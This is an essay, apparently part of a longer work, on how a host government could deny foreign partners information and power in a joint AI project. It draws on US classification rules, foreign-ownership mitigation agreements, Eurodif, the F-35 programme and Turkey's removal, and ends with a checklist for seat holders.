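Comsat's duty to inform the committee may be the easiest rule to adopt. Any representative could ask for the information needed to do the job without first winning a vote. In an AI agreement, that job would have to include checking who was using the model and for what, because a representative who only approved budgets could demand every invoice and still not learn that the army was using the model.

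## How a host government can leave a seat without information or power

A right to demand information usually has an exception for secrets, and the host decides what is secret. The host can also get around the other rights that come with a seat by settling the important questions outside the board, withholding the product a partner paid for, or expelling the partner. If the partners drafted the agreement carelessly, the host can do most of this without breaching it.

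### Secret papers

American officials can classify a document as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. They can also mark it NOFORN, which means no foreigner may see it. If the White House classified an AI project's usage logs and marked them NOFORN, a Dutch governor would get the board papers without the logs.

The rules for American contractors suggest how much information a host government might withhold from a foreigner. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company may show a foreign employee classified information only in rare cases, when the work urgently needs that person's unusual skills and no suitable American is available. Even then, the employee may not see Top Secret documents, intelligence, nuclear weapons data or anything the government has not approved for release to the employee's country. Security officials would probably start from these rules when deciding what to show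 a governor whose seat came from a treaty, although the rules would not automatically apply.

A founding agreement could list what the host may never withhold, such as test results and usage logs, and let each partner name a few people with clearance to read them. For everything else, the host could keep a numbered index of withheld documents with a reason for each. A reviewer trusted by both sides would then read a random sample. If 5 per cent of the indexed documents were withheld without good reason, a sample of 50 would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the share were 1 per cent, the chance would be about 40 per cent.

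The partner would also need a quick way to appeal. American contractors can challenge a classification, but they must wait 60 days for an answer before seeking help from the agency that supervises their security, and 120 days before appealing to a panel of American officials. An AI company might release several models in that time. A seat holder would need a decision within days, from a panel that the host did not control.

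None of this works if the host leaves a document off the index. The partner would then depend on someone inside the project to report the omission, and that person might go to prison for it.

### Owners who cannot see inside their own company

The United States has a system for keeping foreign owners of American defence contractors away from classified information. It applies when a foreign owner has the power to direct a company's affairs in a way that could expose that information or harm classified work. The company must then accept restrictions or lose its own access. *Mitigation Agreements*, a guide from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that supervises contractors' security, compares the main arrangements.

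If a Danish firm owns 25 per cent of a contractor and can appoint a director, the contractor may only have to sign a security control agreement and add an American outside director with a clearance. A foreign firm that controls the contractor faces a stricter special security agreement. It can appoint one or two directors without clearances, who sit with three outside directors and one or two of the company's managers, all Americans with clearances. The owner's directors can argue about budgets and business plans, but a committee of the cleared directors oversees classified matters. The company must also separate its networks from the owner's, and the committee decides how much notice the owner must give before a visit.

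Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the owner has no directors. Three government-approved Americans vote its shares. They need the owner's consent only to sell much of the business, pledge its assets or shares, merge or reorganise it, dissolve it, or file for bankruptcy. A foreign firm that owned every share could therefore block the sale of its factory without knowing which weapons the factory made.

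A foreign-owned company can get access to more classified information if its owner gives up more control. A contractor with a special security agreement may need an official finding that letting it handle Top Secret information is in the national interest, but this isn't required under a proxy agreement, where the owner gives up more control. An AI company with foreign governments among its shareholders, as in Bostrom's scheme, would therefore find it easier to get classified government work if those shareholders had no influence. A veto is the most useful power a foreign government's seat can carry, but it is also the kind most likely to trigger the restrictions.

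Congress could exempt a foreign seat from these rules and write separate ones for the project, but it would have to do so explicitly, because the regulation lets the government impose any restriction it thinks necessary to protect classified information. The partners could also borrow the idea of outside directors. Japan could nominate several Americans with clearances, and the host could accept one of them to sit on the security committee and tell Tokyo only whether the project was keeping to the agreement. Japan would learn little, but more than it would from an uncleared director who had to leave the room.

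### Moving the decision

A host can leave a board's powers untouched and make the decisions elsewhere. The American venture that took over part of TikTok in January 2026 shows that counting seats can be a poor way to judge a foreign party's information or power. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, kept one board seat and less than 20 per cent of the venture, according to Tech Edition's *ByteDance to retain one board seat under US TikTok agreement*. The White House said that Americans with security credentials would hold the other six seats and that an exclusion would apply to ByteDance's director, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Deal Gives Americans 6 of 7 Board Seats, Leavitt Says* (2025). If the exclusion covers security, as at a defence contractor, the American directors can discuss it without ByteDance's director present. The board that Silver Lake, an investment firm, announced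 in January has an American majority and includes TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew.

But ByteDance kept much of TikTok outside the board's control. It still owns the intellectual property in TikTok's recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the venture for a fee, according to EqualOcean's *TikTok CEO Updates U.S. Operations, Announces New Data Security Joint Venture*. ByteDance's American companies keep the advertising, marketing and e-commerce businesses, which bring in most of the revenue. The venture handles data and content security, which is expensive and makes no profit. The American directors therefore have a large majority on a board that doesn't run TikTok's most profitable businesses. They do have some control over the algorithm, which the venture is to retrain on American data, according to Fortune (2026).

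A host could divide an AI project in a similar way. Foreign governments might even get a majority on a board that oversaw safety testing, while the company that trained the models took its instructions from the Pentagon under a separate contract.

Contracts can leave a partner's seat without information or power, as in the F-35 programme, in which the United States and eight partner countries developed a fighter aircraft. Law Insider's *Common use of CONTRACTING PROVISIONS Clause in Contracts* reproduces the relevant part of the partners' agreement, which makes the US Defense Department primarily responsible for the contracts and allows only an official called the contracting officer to give contractors instructions under them. Partners can help plan a purchase and evaluate bids, but they join the negotiations only if the contracting officer or the contracting agency lets them. They can also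 ask for a contractor's cost data, but may not get it if the contractor considers it proprietary.

To counter this, an agreement can define a reserved matter by the action taken, regardless of who decides on it. For example, it could forbid any agency or contractor of the host to deploy a model above a stated capability without the board's consent. It could also give seat holders the right to attend every committee. These clauses would work if the host used a known subcommittee or a published contract to bypass the board. Moving the work into a secret military programme would also breach the agreement, but the host's partners could not respond until they discovered the programme.

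### A share without the product

Iran spent decades as part-owner of a French uranium enrichment plant and never received any uranium from it. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974 to help build the plant, which belonged to the company Eurodif. In return, Iran could buy 10 per cent of the output. It paid another $180 million in 1977 for future supplies.

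Iran at first chose to give up the uranium. After the 1979 revolution, the new government had little interest in nuclear power, cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. It then demanded its loan back, while French companies demanded compensation for the lost business. *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (2021), a published report of one of the resulting court cases, concerns the companies' attempt to seize the loan repayments due to Iran.

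By 1991 Iran had changed its mind and wanted uranium. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* cites French newspaper reports that a settlement collapsed at the last minute that July over the request. Iran had no working nuclear power station and so no obvious civilian use for the uranium. France maintained that the supply contract had expired in 1990. The two governments settled at the end of 1991, and Iran got $1.6 billion for its loan and interest.

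Iran remained an indirect shareholder. Its atomic energy organisation owned 40 per cent of a holding company that owned 25 per cent of Eurodif, which gave Iran an indirect stake of 10 per cent in the plant. But under the 1991 settlement Iran had "no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium", as the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained. The holding company could take part in Eurodif's supervisory board and collect dividends. In February 2007 France blocked Iran's dividends to comply with United Nations sanctions on its nuclear programme. Reuters' *Iran owns 10 percent of French nuclear fuel plant* (2009) described Iran as a "sleeping partner".

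Eurodif's other foreign partners, Belgium, Italy and Spain, could buy uranium but had no access to the enrichment technology. Arms Control Today points out that this made it hard for them to judge decisions about the plant, such as whether to invest in new methods. Governments on an AI board would have the same difficulty if they could use the model but not see how the developers trained it.

A partner in an AI project should therefore have a supply contract separate from its shares, with dates, quantities and a rule that deliveries continue during disputes about money. A promise of access over the internet could prove worth as little as Iran's right to buy uranium, so the partner would be safer still with its own copy of the weights and the chips to run them.

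Denying a partner the product can also hurt the host. Iran has cited Eurodif as proof that it cannot rely on foreign suppliers and must enrich uranium itself. A government that paid for a joint AI project and got nothing would have a similar argument for building its own.

### The F-35's source code

F-35 partners have a say in some real decisions. In the JSF Executive Steering Board's *Decision Memorandum # 5* (2008), all nine governments on the programme's board agreed to change the estimates of how many aircraft they would buy. But a seat on the board did not give them the source code, which engineers need to change the aircraft's software.

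Britain wanted to be able to maintain and upgrade its F-35s without American help, and threatened to cancel plans to buy as many as 138 of them if it couldn't. The two governments reportedly settled the dispute in August 2006, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program*. Three years later, Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, said no partner would get the software code (Wolf 2009, *US to withhold F-35 fighter software codes*). The United States would instead set up a facility, probably at an air base in Florida, to develop software upgrades for the partners (The Aviationist 2009).

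The British defence ministry said it was still confident of getting the data it needed for "operational sovereignty", which it said was the basis of the 2006 agreements, according to Reuters' *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes*. Both governments could claim to be keeping their word, because the data needed might not include the source code.

Britain was in a weak position to press the point because it also wanted the US Senate to approve a treaty easing trade in American arms technology. A congressional source quoted in *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) warned that if Britain got the treaty and then abandoned the F-35 over the code, it would seem to endanger the special relationship.

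An ally in an AI project could have a vote on the model specification and still depend on American engineers to implement any change. If the agreement promised it "the information needed for independent use", the two sides might disagree for years about what that meant. The agreement would do better to name the files, including the weights, the training code and the tools for changing the model. The ally's engineers should also make a small change themselves before the ally pays its full share, to show that the files are complete.

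A host unwilling to hand over the files immediately might leave them with a neutral country, which would release them if the host broke the agreement. This could work even against a determined host if the neutral country received every new version and resisted pressure. But the host would have to trust a foreign government with its most valuable secrets, so it would probably insist on keeping the files at home, where it could refuse to release them.

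### Agendas, late papers and emergencies

Whoever sets a board's agenda can sometimes choose the result without persuading anyone. Suppose three groups of three governments, each with one vote, must decide by simple majority whether to release a model now, release it only to members, or wait. Their preferences are:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Release now | Members only | Wait |
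| Group B | Members only | Wait | Release now |
| Group C | Wait | Release now | Members only |

Releasing now beats a members-only release, which beats waiting, which beats releasing now, each by six votes to three. A chair who wants to release now can hold the first vote between the other two options, then put the winner, a members-only release, against releasing now. A chair who prefers to wait can hold the first vote between releasing now and a members-only release, then put the winner, releasing now, against waiting. The board could prevent this by voting on all three pairs and agreeing in advance to wait if no option beats both of the others. Any member should also be able to add an item to the agenda, since otherwise the chair could avoid an awkward vote.

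A simpler method is to send papers late. A representative who gets a 400-page risk assessment the night before a vote cannot read it properly. This does more harm if the agreement treats a missed deadline as consent. In the F-35 programme, a partner has ten working days to approve what it will pay under a contract. If it misses the deadline, the government placing the contract may treat it as having withdrawn its order. But the ten days start only when the partner receives the proposed contract, so sending it late does not shorten the partner's time to review it. An AI agreement could start the review period once the partner has all the papers, including any test results it has asked for.

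A chair with emergency powers has less need for procedural tricks because it can act without the other members' agreement. NASA can decide technical questions about the space station when the partners run out of time, which gives it some reason to leave them little time. The White House needed only a security concern to interrupt British testing in September 2026. An agreement could make emergency decisions lapse after a week unless the board renews them, and require the host to give its reasons to every member within a day. But a lapse can't reverse a decision to publish the weights, so emergency powers should cover only actions that the board can undo, such as shutting down a model.

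### How Turkey lost its place

Turkey joined the F-35 programme in 2002 and planned to buy up to 100 aircraft, according to Newdick (2026), in *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*. In 2017 it agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air defence system. The United States warned Turkey that it could not have both.

Turkey lost much of its influence over the F-35 programme before it lost its seat. In early June 2019 the Pentagon said it would leave Turkey out of the 12 June meeting of national chiefs, and that updates to the governing documents would go ahead without Turkish input (Department of Defense, *DOD Sets Date to Begin 'Unwinding' Turkey From F-35 Program*, 2019). Turkey was still a partner, and the Pentagon said that none of these steps was irreversible.

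The United States announced Turkey's removal on 17 July, after the first S-400 parts had arrived. Turkish staff lost their access to the programme's offices, according to AIN (2019). Twenty of them had to leave the country by the end of the month, and the United States kept the four jets it had already built for Turkey, according to Marine Corps Times (2019).

Turkish companies made 937 parts for the F-35 and were the only source of about 400 of them. Turkey still lost its place in the program, because the Pentagon had been planning since 2018 to find other suppliers. The Pentagon hoped to stop using Turkish suppliers by March 2020, according to DW's *US removes Turkey from F-35 program* (2019), but Newdick reports that most of their contracts lasted until about 2022. Being hard to replace gained Turkish companies roughly two more years of work. A country that supplies an AI project should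 therefore watch for orders going to its competitors, which may be the earliest sign that the host expects to manage without it.

On 1 December 2026 President Trump said that Turkey had agreed to get rid of its S-400s and that the United States would then supply it with F-35s. Satam (2026), in *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s*, reported on 4 December that this could open the way for Turkey's return to the programme. But nobody has announced where the missiles will go or when, and the State Department says that Turkey's eligibility has not changed. A law that Congress passed after Turkey's removal from the programme forbids any transfer of F-35s to Turkey while it has the S-400. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in October that "the sale cannot go ahead" until Turkey met the legal conditions, according to Manuel (2026), in *US Reaffirms Conditions for Turkey’s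 F-35 Jet Transfer*. Six F-35s built for Turkey are in storage in the United States.

An agreement could make expulsion harder by requiring a vote of the other partners, naming the permitted grounds, and letting the accused country keep its access until the vote. At CERN, for example, the council of member states voted to suspend Russia's observer status, rather than the host countries deciding it themselves. But a host that controls the buildings can still revoke a representative's pass, just as the United States could withhold jets that Turkey had paid for because they were on American soil.

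### Leaving the treaty or overriding it

A host can also end every foreign seat at once by leaving the agreement. In 1978 President Carter gave a year's notice that the United States would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. Several members of Congress sued, arguing that he needed legislative approval, but in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether he did. Presidents have since left other treaties on their own authority.

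Congress can also override the treaty by passing a law. In 1888 it barred Chinese labourers who had left the country from returning, although a treaty with China had promised that they could. The Supreme Court accepted the next year that the law conflicted with the treaty, but ruled that the law prevailed because it was the later of the two. A future Congress could likewise forbid any foreign official to enter an AI data centre, and American courts would enforce the ban.

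The partners could ask Congress to pass a law protecting the agreement. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, although no court has tested whether it can do this. The law on Turkey's F-35s has slowed a president who wants to sell them, and a similar law could make removing an ally from an AI project as hard as readmitting Turkey is now. Congress could repeal such a law, but only in public, which would give the partners some warning.

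The agreement could also bind the host to certain duties after it leaves, such as sharing test results for another year. A host that left to use its advantage would ignore these duties. Its partners would then have only what they already held, such as data centres on their own territory or working kill switches.

### Good reasons for keeping a partner out

The American case against Turkey was serious. The S-400 is designed to shoot down aircraft like the F-35, and if Turkey operated both, the S-400's radar could collect data on how to detect the F-35. The White House called the S-400 a "Russian intelligence collection platform". Other partners had an interest in keeping that data from Russia, since their own pilots would fly the F-35. France also had good reason not to send enriched uranium to a country with no power station to use it in.

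The people a partner sends may also be spies, as Klaus Fuchs was at Los Alamos. A government with a veto could threaten to hold up a safety fix until it got a trade concession. A host that could never exclude anyone would be unwise to offer a seat.

An exclusion is easier to defend if it is no broader than the danger. Keeping Turkish pilots and aircraft away from the S-400 protected the F-35's secrets, but rewriting the programme's documents without Turkey did not. The other partners understandably did not want a country that might soon be out of the programme to help write their rules. In an AI project, the host might reasonably hide the location of a data centre's backup power from a partner it suspected of spying, but that suspicion would not justify hiding which agencies used the model.

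### What a seat holder would notice

A foreign government knows immediately when the host expels it, refuses to hand over code or misses a delivery. It should notice late papers by the second or third meeting. It may discover only after several months that the host has been replacing its suppliers, and it may never find out if the host has left documents out of the index or started a secret programme.

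A host that wanted to avoid a confrontation would combine methods that are hard to notice. It could give a foreign governor an office, all the unclassified papers and a vote on every budget, while a committee of Americans with clearances decided how to use the model. The governor would have no single refusal to complain about and might tell his government that the arrangement was working.

Few countermeasures would stop a host prepared to break the agreement. It can ignore an appeals panel, falsify an index and lock the partner out. But it cannot easily take back what it has already transferred, such as weights or chips in the partner's hands, or engineers' knowledge of how to modify the model. A partner that pays in instalments also keeps some leverage until the last payment.

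The weaker clauses are still worth having. Many exclusions come from cautious security officers who have no plan to dominate anyone, and an official who must write down a reason for withholding a document may decide that it is not so secret after all. The clauses also make deliberate exclusion easier to detect. Without an index, the host can explain away a missing usage log as an administrative matter. If the agreement requires an index, omitting the log from it is a breach, which a leaked copy of the log would prove.

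### A checklist for a working seat

In American rules on foreign investment, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters", whether or not anyone uses it. That power can come from a board seat, a special share or a contract. A government can examine its own seat in a similar way by asking what its representative could actually do this month.

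- Which decision did our representative last change or delay? If there is none after a year, either the host takes our views into account beforehand or the board does not decide anything important.
- Can our representative say which government agencies used the newest model last month, and for what?
- When did the papers for the last important vote arrive, and did they include the full test results?
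- Does the host list what it withholds, and has anyone outside its government checked the list?
- Which committees, contractors and agencies can train, copy or use a model without asking the board?
- Can our representative put an item on the agenda and get a vote on it?
- If the host cut us off tonight, what could we still run tomorrow, and could our own engineers modify it?
- Who can remove us, on what grounds, and would we keep our access while we contested the decision?
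- Could the president end the agreement alone, or would Congress have to vote?
- Is the host looking for another supplier of whatever we contribute?
- If the host ignored our vote, what would it lose within a month?
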